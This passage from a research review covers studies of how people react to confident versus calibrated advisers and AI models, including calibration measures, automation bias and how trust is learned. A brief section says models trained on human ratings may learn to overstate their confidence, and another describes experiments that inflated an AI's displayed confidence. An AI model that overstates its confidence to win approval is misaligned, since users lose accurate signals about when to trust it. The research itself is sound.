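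The participant would then see two unnamed models that both choose her top label, one with 0.60 confidence and the other with 0.90. These numbers would stay the same on easy and hard questions, so the options could not cause a change in her choices. She would say which model is closest to her view and, separately, which she would rely on if she could answer again for a reward. Half the participants would answer the reliance question first, in case one answer influences the other.

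| Explanation | Which model is closest? | Which would you rely on? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People report their doubt | The 0.60 model when her own confidence is below about 0.75 | No shift towards the 0.60 model when she is unsure |
| Hard questions come with different options | No change with difficulty | No change with difficulty |
| Unsure people want to see alternatives | No clear prediction | The 0.60 model more often when she is unsure |

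More than one explanation could be partly right. If people report their doubt when asked which model is closest to them, but look for certainty when they need help, unsure participants would pick the 0.60 model as closest and still rely on the 0.90 model. *Why not both?* (2023) similarly analysed participants' confidence and a model's confidence as separate influences on trust. Both affected trust, and high model confidence raised it by 3.7%.

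A participant could still choose to rely on the 0.60 model only because she distrusts high confidence. To test whether she wants to see the probabilities of the other answers, the researchers could offer her the same model in two forms, one showing only "neutral, 60%" and the other showing all three probabilities. Both forms have the same confidence, so a preference for the second would have to come from the extra information or the way it looks.

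The researchers should keep low scorers in the sample and use attention checks to remove careless participants. They could then test whether people who are less confident on average choose differently from others, and whether the same person chooses differently on questions where she is less confident than usual.

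## Which of two advisers do people prefer when one sounds more certain?

In the experiments most similar to a choice between models A and B, most students preferred the more confident of two human advisers who had made the same predictions. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, attributed this to the confidence heuristic, the habit of taking confidence as a sign of knowledge. Other researchers have found that people prefer the less certain adviser, though usually under different conditions.

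### Two financial advisers who made the same predictions

Price and Stone ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers. Both advisers estimated the chance that each of a series of fictional stocks would rise. The moderate adviser was fairly well calibrated, and the extreme adviser was overconfident.

In *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), the two advisers always gave the same answer on whether a stock would rise or fall, but the extreme adviser was 15 percentage points more confident than the moderate one. If the moderate adviser gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, the extreme adviser gave it 80%. Students also learned how the advisers had done, and both were right about 18 of the 24 stocks.

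Students tended to prefer the extreme adviser in all three experiments. Two-thirds said they would rather hire that adviser, according to *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*, a press release from Stone's university, Wake Forest. In the second and third experiments, an adviser's confidence also affected how knowledgeable students thought the adviser was. In the third, it affected how often they thought the adviser had been right, even though the two advisers had identical records.

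These experiments are closer to choosing an adviser than the study by Kural and colleagues, who asked people to match their own confidence. But the students made no predictions of their own and, as Sah and colleagues point out, don't seem to have earned anything for choosing well. They may not have paid much attention to the advisers' records.

### An overconfident adviser can look more accurate

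Students who did pay attention could also have preferred the extreme adviser, because that adviser's numbers were usually closer to what happened. Suppose the moderate adviser was 75% confident about every stock and the extreme adviser 90%, and that the outcome counts as 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it didn't.

| Over 24 stocks, 18 predicted correctly | Moderate adviser (0.75) | Extreme adviser (0.90) |
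| --- | --- | --- |
| Stocks on which this adviser was closer to the outcome | 6 | 18 |
| Average distance from the outcome | 0.375 | 0.300 |
| Average squared distance | 0.188 | 0.210 |

The extreme adviser was closer on every stock that both got right, and also closer on average. The moderate adviser does better only when large misses count for more, as they do when the distances are squared. Researchers often judge forecasts by the average squared distance, called the Brier score, because an adviser can expect the best score only by reporting the true probability. When the distances aren't squared, an adviser can score better by exaggerating. If predictions come true 75% of the time, an adviser who claims to be 100% sure will have an average distance of 0.25, compared with 0.375 for one who claims to be 75% sure.

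Sah and colleagues suggest that this could explain at least part of the students' preference. Price and Stone had considered a related possibility, that students liked the extreme adviser because more extreme judgments are easier to tell apart.

The record contained evidence of overconfidence. In the simplified example, a calibrated adviser who was 90% sure of each of the 24 predictions would get six or more wrong only about 3% of the time. But to notice the overconfidence, a student had to count the misses and compare them with the adviser's claims.

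The students also had only numbers and outcomes to judge by. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (2018) argues that the confidence heuristic should influence judgments most when it is hard to give arguments for them. On questions that people can reason through, someone who knows the answer can sometimes persuade others without sounding confident. Kural and colleagues' participants also saw only percentages, whereas a chatbot can explain its answer.

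### People can prefer a probability to a flat prediction

An adviser can be sure of herself and still say that an outcome is uncertain. Gaertig and Simmons separated advisers' confidence from the uncertainty in their advice in 11 studies with 4,806 participants (*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, 2018). In many of these studies, people predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games using advice that drew on betting markets. Some advisers began with "I am not sure" and others didn't. Separately, some advisers said the Chicago Cubs would win, while others gave the team a 57% chance (*Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, Chicago Booth Review, 2020).

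Participants disliked advisers who said they were not sure, but they didn't dislike probabilities. The blog post *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022) quotes the results for each wording:

| Wording | How people rated it |
| --- | --- |
| "I am not sure but…" | Worse than the same advice without it |
| "I am very confident that…" | Better than the same advice without it |
| "There is a 57% chance that…" | Better than a flat prediction |
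| "There is about a 57% chance that…" | Better than a flat prediction |
| "I am X% confident that…" | About the same as a flat prediction |
| "…will probably win" | Worse than a flat prediction |

People seem to have responded better when the game was uncertain than when the adviser was. A later paper in the journal *Cognition*, *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"*, reports a similar difference for claims of certainty.

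In the last two studies, participants chose between two advisers. When the first gave a flat prediction and the second gave an approximate probability, 82.4% chose the second. When the advisers swapped styles, 16.2% chose the second. So more than four-fifths chose the adviser who gave a probability in both cases.

This result may differ from Price and Stone's because the choices were different. Price and Stone's students compared a higher probability with a lower one, while Gaertig and Simmons's participants compared a probability with a flat prediction that gave none. A flat prediction also looks naive in baseball, where weaker teams often win. In one of the 2018 studies, people preferred probabilities to flat predictions more strongly when the probability was higher. People may therefore like advisers to give a probability and prefer it to be high. If so, they could like model B's "neutral,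 60%" more than a plain "neutral" but less than model A's "neutral, 95%".

Stating uncertainty can also make people more willing to follow advice. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports a later set of 12 studies, with 17,615 participants, that kept the adviser's best guess the same and varied whether a confidence interval came with it. In one study, participants predicted the total points in each of several football games and then saw a statistical model's best guess. Half of them also saw a range that had a 75% chance of containing the true total. Participants then chose whether to submit their own number or the model's, with a bonus for accuracy.

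In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with an interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant. The effect didn't depend on whether the interval was 75% or 95%, on the quality of the advice, or on whether people knew the adviser's past results. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that an interval helps people see when their own guess is unreasonable. Ten of the studies presented the advice as coming from a statistical model, so the result is not limited to human advisers. But each participant saw only one version of the advice, so nobody chose between an adviser who gave intervals and one who didn't.

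### Reflective people may distrust high confidence

The confidence heuristic also seems to depend on who is judging. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, to measure how reflective people were. Less reflective people saw high confidence as a sign of expertise. More reflective people tended to see it as a sign of incompetence, and thought moderately confident forecasters were more expert. This reversal appeared both when people rated a single forecaster and when they chose between forecasters, on topics including financial advice, product performance and sports.

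Reflective people stopped penalizing high confidence when the situation suggested that a forecaster could reasonably be certain. A reflective person might distrust model A's 0.95 on the headphones pair, because she can see the case for entailment, but accept the same number on a pair with an obvious answer. This may also explain why Kural and colleagues' participants picked less confident options more often on hard questions, though only for those who noticed that a question was hard.

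Price and Stone's third experiment seems to conflict with this. It suggested that students with a higher "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy thinking hard, were more likely to prefer the extreme adviser. But the puzzles test whether people avoid tempting mistakes, which is different from enjoying thinking hard. The feedback may also matter, because a student who carefully compared every forecast with its outcome would have seen that the extreme adviser was closer three times out of four.

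Palmeira and Heath also found that forecasters seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. A forecaster could seem more expert even after lowering her average confidence, if her confidence also varied more. Such variation is a sensible cue when it tracks accuracy. For example, a model that reports 0.95 confidence on some questions and 0.55 on others helps people decide which answers to check, provided it is right more often on the first group. Price and Stone's extreme adviser added the same 15 points to every forecast, which raised average confidence but left its variability unchanged.

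### Feedback can turn confidence into a disadvantage

Sah and colleagues tested whether people penalize overconfidence when they can see it. In their first study, 184 people estimated strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, dividing their probability among 14 ten-pound ranges. An adviser who had supposedly seen a full-body photograph then named one range and said how confident they were in it, and participants could revise their answers. More accurate answers gave participants a better chance of winning $100.

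Each participant had one of four fictional advisers. Two averaged 95% confidence and two averaged 30%. At each level of confidence, one adviser was right about all of the first five photographs and the other was wrong about all five. Participants learned the true weight each time. After five more photographs, they rated their adviser's credibility, with higher numbers meaning more credible:

| Adviser's average confidence | Right on the first five | Wrong on the first five |
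| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 4.00 | 2.23 |
| 30% | 3.67 | 2.84 |

High confidence raised the credibility of accurate advisers and lowered that of inaccurate ones. Sah and colleagues also measured how far people moved towards the advice:

persuasiveness = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

The score measures how far people move from their first guess toward an adviser's estimate. A person who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 from an adviser and changes her answer to 164 scores 14/20, or 0.7. Scores averaged 0.84 with accurate advisers and 0.54 with inaccurate ones, and the adviser's confidence made no significant difference.

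The confident adviser's mistakes were easy to notice. If its stated 95% confidence had been accurate, five errors in a row would happen about three times in ten million. Price and Stone's extreme adviser was right three-quarters of the time, which makes overconfidence much harder to notice. An AI model whose confidence is 10 or 15 percentage points too high is more like that adviser.

In the second study, 377 people judged five photographs each. Sah and colleagues gave some of them free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, gave others none, and offered the rest feedback at a price. Average persuasiveness was:

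| Feedback | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The difference with free feedback could easily be chance. Without feedback, people moved almost all the way to a confident adviser's answer, whether or not it was right, but their credibility ratings showed some reservations. They rated confident advisers at 3.54 and unconfident ones at 3.20, while people in the free-feedback group gave 4.41 to a confident adviser they knew to be accurate.

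Participants could buy feedback on a photograph with one lottery ticket, and could earn at most two tickets for each photograph. Of the people with an unconfident adviser, 53% bought feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. Confidence therefore made people less likely to check the advice, as well as more likely to follow it. Confident advisers were about twice as persuasive as unconfident ones among people who didn't buy feedback (0.83 against 0.42), but about equally persuasive among buyers (0.67 against 0.68). Buyers may already have differed from the others, so the random assignment to free feedback or none is better evidence that feedback matters.

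Relying on confidence without feedback can be reasonable. Sah and colleagues note that confidence often rises with accuracy when advisers report it naturally, though the link can be weak. They removed that link in their experiment by setting confidence and accuracy separately.

People also use other cues when they have no feedback. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (2024), participants met two advisers and then chose between them. Without feedback, they leaned towards advisers who tended to agree with them, but with feedback they overwhelmingly chose an accurate adviser over an agreeable one. Two models that always give the same answer agree with a person equally often, so agreement can't help her choose between them. If she also has no feedback, their confidence may be the only difference she can see.

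### Competition encourages overconfidence

If confidence wins customers, advisers have a reason to exaggerate it. *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011) tested this in experiments where advisers tried to sell their advice. Advisers competed with other sellers in the first experiment and each had a single customer in the second. They were overconfident in both, and overconfidence helped them sell, but they were more overconfident when they had to compete. In a third experiment, competition still drove overconfidence when some advisers were better than others.

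AI companies compete for users too, and people's preferences can affect a model's confidence through training. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models stated an average confidence of 88% but were right 79% of the time, partly because the test questions were hard. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers. The paper suggests that if people rate confident answers higher, this training may teach models to report more confidence than they should.

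### Choosing between AI advisers

No published experiment appears to have asked people to choose between AI models that give the same answer and differ only in confidence. The closest experiment, in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), varied the advisers' reasons. Its 121 participants completed a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a work presentation.

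Three chatbots responded to each dilemma. Two recommended the option that best fitted the participant's values, but only one gave reasons based on the value she ranked higher. If she ranked kindness above achievement, both would recommend going to the party, one because being there shows care for a friend and the other because it improves her reputation. The third chatbot would recommend staying home, but its reason would also be based on kindness, since she could be a better friend in the long run if she didn't overextend herself.

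Participants chose which of three chatbots they would ask about a similar decision. The two that made the same recommendation were about equally popular. The one with matching reasons got 31% of the choices and the other got 29% (p = 0.54), while the third chatbot got 40%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two that agreed ran from about 4 points in favor of the one without matching reasons to 7 points in favor of the one with them, so any average preference between these two was probably small.

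Park and colleagues could have missed a preference between the first two chatbots, because participants who chose the third never said which of the other two they liked better. All three chatbots argued confidently, so the study can't show whether people would choose a more confident one. The dilemmas also had no correct answers, so participants couldn't judge accuracy.

The experiments with human advisers suggest that more people would choose model A than model B if they saw only the labels and percentages and had no feedback. This prediction is tentative because people may treat a percentage from a computer as the result of a calculation and one from a person as a boast. The preference could also be weaker or reversed among reflective people on ambiguous questions.

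### When several AIs agree

People who consult several AI models may also treat agreement between them as a sign of certainty. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people 50 predictions to make. Depending on their group, participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a partner again. They answered, rated their confidence from 0 to 6, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then answered and rated their confidence again. Each AI was a simple model, 70% accurate, that gave a prediction and a short explanation.

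With three AIs, participants' average confidence changed as follows:

| Task | All three AIs agreed | Two against one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 3.90 → 4.41 | 3.47 → 3.26 |
| Reoffending | 3.66 → 4.06 | 3.69 → 3.46 |
| Dating | 3.86 → 4.26 | 3.58 → 3.36 |

Unanimous advice raised confidence in all three tasks, and a split lowered it. With five AIs, unanimous advice again raised confidence, a four-to-one split made no significant difference, and a three-to-two split lowered confidence significantly in two of the three tasks.

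Unanimity also made people more likely to change their answers. In the income task, participants who disagreed with the majority of a three-AI panel switched to its answer 84% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 44% of the time when it was split. When participants were right and the majority was wrong, they kept their answer 21% of the time against a unanimous panel and 60% of the time against a split one.

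Tsuchiya and Baba did not randomly assign whether the AIs agreed, and the AIs probably agreed more often on easier cases. In the income task, participants were more confident about the cases on which the AIs agreed even before they saw the advice. But this initial difference doesn't easily explain why their confidence then rose after unanimous advice and fell after split advice.

Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, because unanimous panels were more accurate than the participants' first answers. Agreement is stronger evidence when the AIs are more independent. Tsuchiya and Baba's models had all learned from the same 500 cases, so they could share mistakes. Three copies of one model would agree every time without adding any information. Agreement on a label can also hide doubt. For example, models A, B and C would look unanimous on a panel that displayed only their labels.

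## Are people more likely to follow an AI when it reports high confidence?

In most experiments, people are more likely to follow an AI when it reports high confidence. A reader who first answered "entailment" for the headphones pair would probably switch more readily after seeing "neutral, 95%" from model A than "neutral, 60%" from model B. Whether switching helps her depends on how good the advice is and whether the AI is right more often when it is more confident. Exaggerating an AI's confidence has improved people's answers in some experiments and done harm in others.

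### Exaggerated confidence can improve people's answers

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, took roughly calibrated advice and raised its displayed confidence. People who saw the altered advice gave more accurate final answers than people who saw the original.

Each participant answered 32 questions with two possible answers. Depending on the task, they judged the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, or a person's income level. They answered by moving a pointer along a scale between the two options, so its position also showed how sure they were. A marker then showed the advice on the same scale, and they could move their pointer again. Confident answers earned them more money if right and lost them more if wrong. The researchers made the advice, which stood in for an AI's,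 by averaging the answers of earlier participants.

In a first round, 246 participants changed their response about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore modelled advice-taking in two stages, predicting first whether a person reacts to the advice and then how much they change their response if they do. They trained a small neural network for each stage, using the person's first response, the advice, and details such as age and sex.

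They then searched for the way of displaying confidence that would lead to the best final answers, according to this model of human behaviour. If p is the AI's real confidence in its answer, the display shows

displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × L + b))), where L = log(p / (1 − p))

L is the log-odds, another way of writing a probability. It is 0 when p is 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 leaves the confidence unchanged. With a = 1 and b = 1, a confidence of 0.60 becomes 0.80 and one of 0.90 becomes 0.96. The AI's answers stay the same, and so does their order from least to most confident. The best value of b was large, so even advice that was barely better than a coin toss looked fairly confident.

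The researchers showed 50 new American participants per task either the AI's honest confidence or an exaggerated version. Exaggeration raised participants' final accuracy in nearly all the tasks. When they repeated the experiment with British participants, exaggeration raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on the paintings task and 1.7 on the cities task. With both countries combined, the improvement was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009).

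The likely reason is that people had been ignoring good advice. With two possible answers, exactly one side is right whenever a person and her adviser disagree. If the person is right with probability h, the advice with probability q, and their mistakes are unrelated, then

P(advice is right | they disagree) = q(1 − h) / [q(1 − h) + h(1 − q)]

Working alone, people in the first round placed 64% of the paintings correctly, and the advice in the later test was right about 90% of them. By the formula, the advice is then right in 84% of disagreements, so almost anything that makes people switch more often will help. For sarcasm, where people were right 73% of the time and the advice 78%, the advice is right in only 57% of disagreements. Both figures would be higher if people and the advice tended to make the same mistakes. The difference between the two tasks fits the American results, in which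 exaggeration helped more with paintings and cities than with the two tasks where the advice was less accurate.

Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that exaggerating an AI's confidence can mislead users, and they don't recommend doing it in practice. Their participants never learned which advice had been wrong, so the experiment can't show what happens once people notice the exaggeration.

### One AI with three levels of confidence

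In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test of confidence by keeping the AI's accuracy the same and changing only the confidence it reported. Participants judged whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

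The first experiment had 42 people in each group, who practiced on ten photographs without feedback and then did 30 more. In the second, the researchers told another 126 people during practice whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and showed them the right answers. Nobody got feedback on the final 30 photographs.

| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted, no help | Advice adopted, with help | Gain in accuracy, no help | Gain in accuracy, with help |
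| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 40% | 45% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% | 57% | 59% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 70% | 46% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Without help, a difference of 20 percentage points in stated confidence raised adoption by almost 30 points. But people gained the most from the calibrated AI, even though they followed another one more often. Li and colleagues' participants had less to gain from following the AI more often, because people working alone already recognized 65% of these photographs. If the group with the calibrated AI started near 65%, it ended at about 77%, which is better than the AI itself. Those participants must have been fairly good at choosing when to follow it. The overconfident AI also led people to follow it when it was wrong.

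In the first experiment, only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI recognized that it was overconfident, and only 12 of the 42 with the underconfident AI recognized that it was underconfident. With help, the numbers rose to 31 and 32.

But the people who knew about the overconfidence followed the AI too little. They had good reason to subtract about ten points from each percentage, but they also lost trust in the answers, which were as accurate as before. The warning may have encouraged this, because its example described an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Participants also got the warning and the feedback together, so the experiment can't show which of them reduced trust.

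### When high confidence points to the wrong answer

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found much greater harm than Li and colleagues did. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each one, saw a suggestion from a simulated AI that was "highly", "moderately" or "slightly" confident, and answered again. People in a pilot study solved only about 26% of the puzzles, and the researchers scripted the AI to be right on half.

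Fregosi and colleagues call the AI calibrated on eight puzzles, where it was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. They call it miscalibrated on seven, where it was either wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. It had medium confidence on the other five. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by only 2 on the miscalibrated ones.

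Two measures show where people went wrong. *Automation bias* covers puzzles that a participant first solved correctly but on which the AI was wrong. It compares how often participants then abandoned the right answer with how often they kept it:

automation bias = odds(right at first, AI wrong, wrong at the end) / odds(right at first, AI wrong, right at the end)

*Conservatism bias* covers puzzles on which the participant was wrong and the AI right, and compares staying wrong with accepting the correction:

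conservatism bias = odds(wrong at first, AI right, wrong at the end) / odds(wrong at first, AI right, right at the end)

For both, a value above 1 means the harmful outcome was more common than the good one. Participants also rated, from 1 to 4, how useful each suggestion was.

| AI's confidence | Automation bias | Conservatism bias | Average usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 | 2.48 |
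| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 | 1.87 |

People who had the right answer usually kept it when the AI was wrong, but high confidence from the AI made them more likely to give it up. Low confidence did more harm, because people mostly rejected corrections when the AI was only "slightly" confident. People also found confident suggestions more useful.

Fregosi and colleagues also report the two biases separately for calibrated and miscalibrated advice, but this adds almost no new evidence. Wrong advice counted as miscalibrated exactly when its confidence was high, so the automation bias for miscalibrated advice is again 0.46. The study mainly shows that people followed high-confidence advice and dismissed low-confidence advice, whether or not the advice was right.

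The difference between 20 points and 2 is also hard to generalize. All participants saw the same puzzles in the same order, so the two sets may have differed in difficulty. The result also depends on how often the AI was right in each set. People who solve a quarter of the puzzles alone can gain much more from right advice than they can lose from wrong advice.

### Why the two results can both be true

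Fregosi and colleagues say their findings partly challenge those of Vodrahalli and colleagues, but the two studies changed confidence in different ways. Vodrahalli and colleagues raised it while keeping the answers in the same order from least to most confident, so advice that looked more confident was still more likely to be right. In Fregosi and colleagues' miscalibrated puzzles, high confidence always meant that the AI was wrong. Across the 15 puzzles with high or low confidence, the label correctly indicated whether the AI was right in only eight, barely better than chance.

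Following the exaggerated advice was also less risky, because it was wrong on 10% to 22% of the questions, while the puzzle-solving AI was wrong on half. If model A is only a sharpened version of B, A's reported confidence of 0.95 could therefore help a reader who tends to ignore good advice, but it would harm one who was already good at telling which of B's answers to accept.

Even accurate confidence scores don't always improve people's decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people accepted an AI's high-confidence recommendations more often than its low-confidence ones but made no better decisions overall. The cases on which the AI had low confidence were also hard for people, so they had nothing better to rely on when they rejected its advice.

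### Do people reject confident accusations?

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, seem to have found the opposite of the usual pattern. They had 373 people read ten short statements about events such as car accidents and operations. Each statement came with a verdict from a fictitious lie detector, on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to 50 (certainly true), and participants judged the statement on the same scale. The detector was 89% accurate for one group and 54% accurate for the other.

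The more confident the detector was, the further people's verdicts were from its own, especially when it called a statement a lie. On average, people placed the statements it called lies 19 points closer to "true" than the detector did, and the statements it called true 5 points closer to "lie".

But this distance can grow even when confidence makes people follow the AI more. Suppose a participant always answers halfway between the midpoint and the detector's verdict. If the detector shows −5, she answers −2.5, which is 2.5 points from the verdict. If it shows −45, she answers −22.5, which is 22.5 points from the verdict. The more confident verdict made her much more willing to call the statement a lie, but by this measure she rejected that verdict more strongly.

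The contrast between accusations and other verdicts is better evidence, because the scale is equally long in both directions. Ignoring the direction of the gap, Loconte and colleagues found that it grew with confidence for "lie" verdicts but not significantly for "true" ones. People seem reluctant to go along with a confident accusation. Loconte and colleagues suggest this is because people usually assume others are honest, overrate their own ability to spot lies, and face a social cost for wrongly accusing someone. Because every participant saw the detector's verdict before answering, the experiment can't show whether a confident accusation pushed people away or just failed to overcome a belief they already had.

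This reluctance made them less accurate. On a standard score for telling true statements from lies, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the better detector scored 0.90 and the people using it scored 0.76. But ignoring the detector's stated confidence would not have made them less accurate, because the researchers had assigned it at random and a "very confident" verdict was no more likely to be right than an "indecisive" one.

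### A confident assistant whose mistakes people caught

In the other apparent exception, Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (*Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*, 2021) asked 54 people to sort 79 customer messages to a phone company into 21 categories, such as "Network Complaints" and "Swap Device". Some worked alone. The others used one of two AI assistants, which listed the five most probable categories with a percentage for each.

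| | Weak assistant | Strong assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages it learned from | 21 | 221 |
| Accuracy | 44% | 59% |
| Confidence | Often very high, even when wrong | More moderate |
| People agreed with its top category | 45% | 64% |
| People agreed with its mistakes | 11% | 26% |
| People's own accuracy | 79% | 78% |

By a rough calculation from the table, people agreed with about 88% of the weak assistant's right suggestions and 90% of the strong assistant's. Desmond and colleagues suggest that the weak assistant's confident mistakes made people distrust it and check its suggestions more carefully. General distrust is a poor explanation, though, because one would expect it to make people reject more right suggestions too. The 88% comes from the weak assistant's overall agreement rate of 45%. It was wrong on 56% of messages and people agreed with 11% of those, which accounts for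 about 6 of the 45 percentage points. The remaining 39 come from the 44% of messages it got right.

More likely, the weak assistant's mistakes were easier to see. An assistant that has learned from one example per category will make some obvious errors, while a better one tends to fail on messages that could plausibly belong to two categories. But this can't easily explain the whole difference. The weak assistant made about 44 mistakes and the strong one about 32. Suppose the weak assistant made all of the strong one's mistakes plus 12 obvious ones that nobody accepted. People would then have agreed with about 19% of its mistakes, but they actually agreed with 11%. Its other wrong suggestions must also have been less tempting, either because the categories were less plausible or because the high percentages put people off.

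The experiment can't separate these possibilities, because the assistants differed in accuracy, in confidence and in which messages they got wrong. A fair test would show participants the same suggestions with different confidence percentages. One participant complained that the assistant was sometimes "clearly way off the mark" with very high confidence, but that person was using the strong assistant.

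Confidence can also matter less when people have something else to judge an answer by. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions together with AI partners, and an AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer. Explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. Participants in most of the other experiments saw little more than an answer and a level of confidence.

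### People can learn what an AI's confidence means

People who use the same AI repeatedly could learn to correct for its overconfidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested how well people do this. They showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. Participants judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. They did this 50 times and earned a cent for each correct judgement.

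The numbers of dots were equal, so watching them didn't help. The only useful information was the AI's confidence, and its meaning depended on the group. The AI was right half the time in every group. The typical confidence below is the middle value before rounding to the nearest 10% for display.

| Group | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | People's accuracy, first 10 trials | People's accuracy, last 10 trials |
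| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with the overconfident and underconfident AIs as with the standard one. They had learned, for example, that the overconfident AI was usually wrong when it reported 50% confidence. The reversed AI, which was more likely to be right when it reported low confidence, was much harder to learn.

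Li and Steyvers explain this with a model of how a person translates the AI's stated confidence c into her own estimate v of the chance that it is right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is her baseline trust, which raises or lowers all her estimates, and w is her sensitivity to the AI's confidence. Someone who takes the percentages at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. She ignores the percentages if w is 0 and treats high confidence as a bad sign if w is negative.

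The model's estimates for participants before any feedback average about b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. A person with those values thinks an AI is right 65% of the time when it reports 50% confidence, and 89% of the time when it reports 90%. So at 50% confidence, people initially expected the AI to be right more often than it reported. They also expected higher confidence to mean higher accuracy, as the confidence heuristic predicts.

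After each trial, the person compares her estimate with the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference is her prediction error, and she uses it to adjust both numbers:

error = g − v

new b = b + (learning rate for b) × error

new w = w + (learning rate for w) × error × log(c / (1 − c))

This is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists developed to explain how animals learn to associate events. The learning rates control how strongly she reacts, and they can differ after right and wrong answers. When c is 50%, the last term is zero, so the trial can change her baseline trust but not her sensitivity to confidence.

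Suppose the AI reports 90% confidence and is wrong. The person had put its chance of being right at 0.89, so her error is −0.89. In the overconfident group, the learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for baseline trust (b) and 0.05 for sensitivity to reported confidence (w). Her baseline trust therefore falls from 0.60 to 0.19, while her sensitivity falls only from 0.69 to 0.59. The next time the AI reports 90%, she will think it has an 82% chance of being right. She now trusts the AI less at every level of reported confidence, but she still expects it to be right more often when it reports higher confidence.

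After many such adjustments, the overconfident group had a baseline of −1.9 and a sensitivity of about 2.8. At those values, people would treat a reported 50% as a 13% chance of being right, and a reported 90% as a chance of about 99%. People had become more sceptical of the AI overall but also more responsive to differences in its confidence.

In the reversed group, 44% of people failed to learn, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. Li and Steyvers counted people as learners if they were right on more than 60% of the last 20 trials. This overstates the learning a little, since about 13% of people who guessed at random would pass. The reversed group's learners ended with a sensitivity of −2.15, so they had learned to treat high confidence as a warning. Those who failed to learn ended near zero, so they had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but had not started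 treating it as a bad one.

The experiment made the AI's pattern unusually easy to learn, because feedback was immediate and a participant who knew the pattern could have been right 97% of the time. A real AI's confidence levels for right and wrong answers usually overlap much more. Participants also had no useful opinion of their own. People rely less on advice when they feel sure, and a reader of the headphones pair would weigh the AI's confidence against her own.

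### A few confident mistakes can reduce trust for a long time

Learning quickly from an AI's mistakes can backfire when those mistakes are temporary. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) tested this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with an AI's answer and confidence. For each one, they decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision, and then learned the result.

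For one group, the AI's confidence was a useful guide throughout. Two other groups had the same kind of AI for ten questions, then five questions where its confidence was misleading, then 45 more normal questions. On the five misleading questions, the AI was wrong with 70–100% confidence in one group and right with 10–40% confidence in the other.

Confident mistakes did more harm than unconfident right answers. People who saw confident mistakes bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents for those who saw no misleading answers. After the misleading questions, people who had seen confident mistakes earned an average of 4.0 cents per question, compared with 4.2 for those who had seen unconfident right answers and 5.2 for those who had seen neither.

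Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident mistakes the AI made. One mistake had no clear effect on people's bets, but three lowered them. By the last 20 questions, people who had seen five were again judging whether the AI was right almost as accurately as people who had seen none (90% against 92%), but they still bet less, 5.3 cents on average instead of 6.8.

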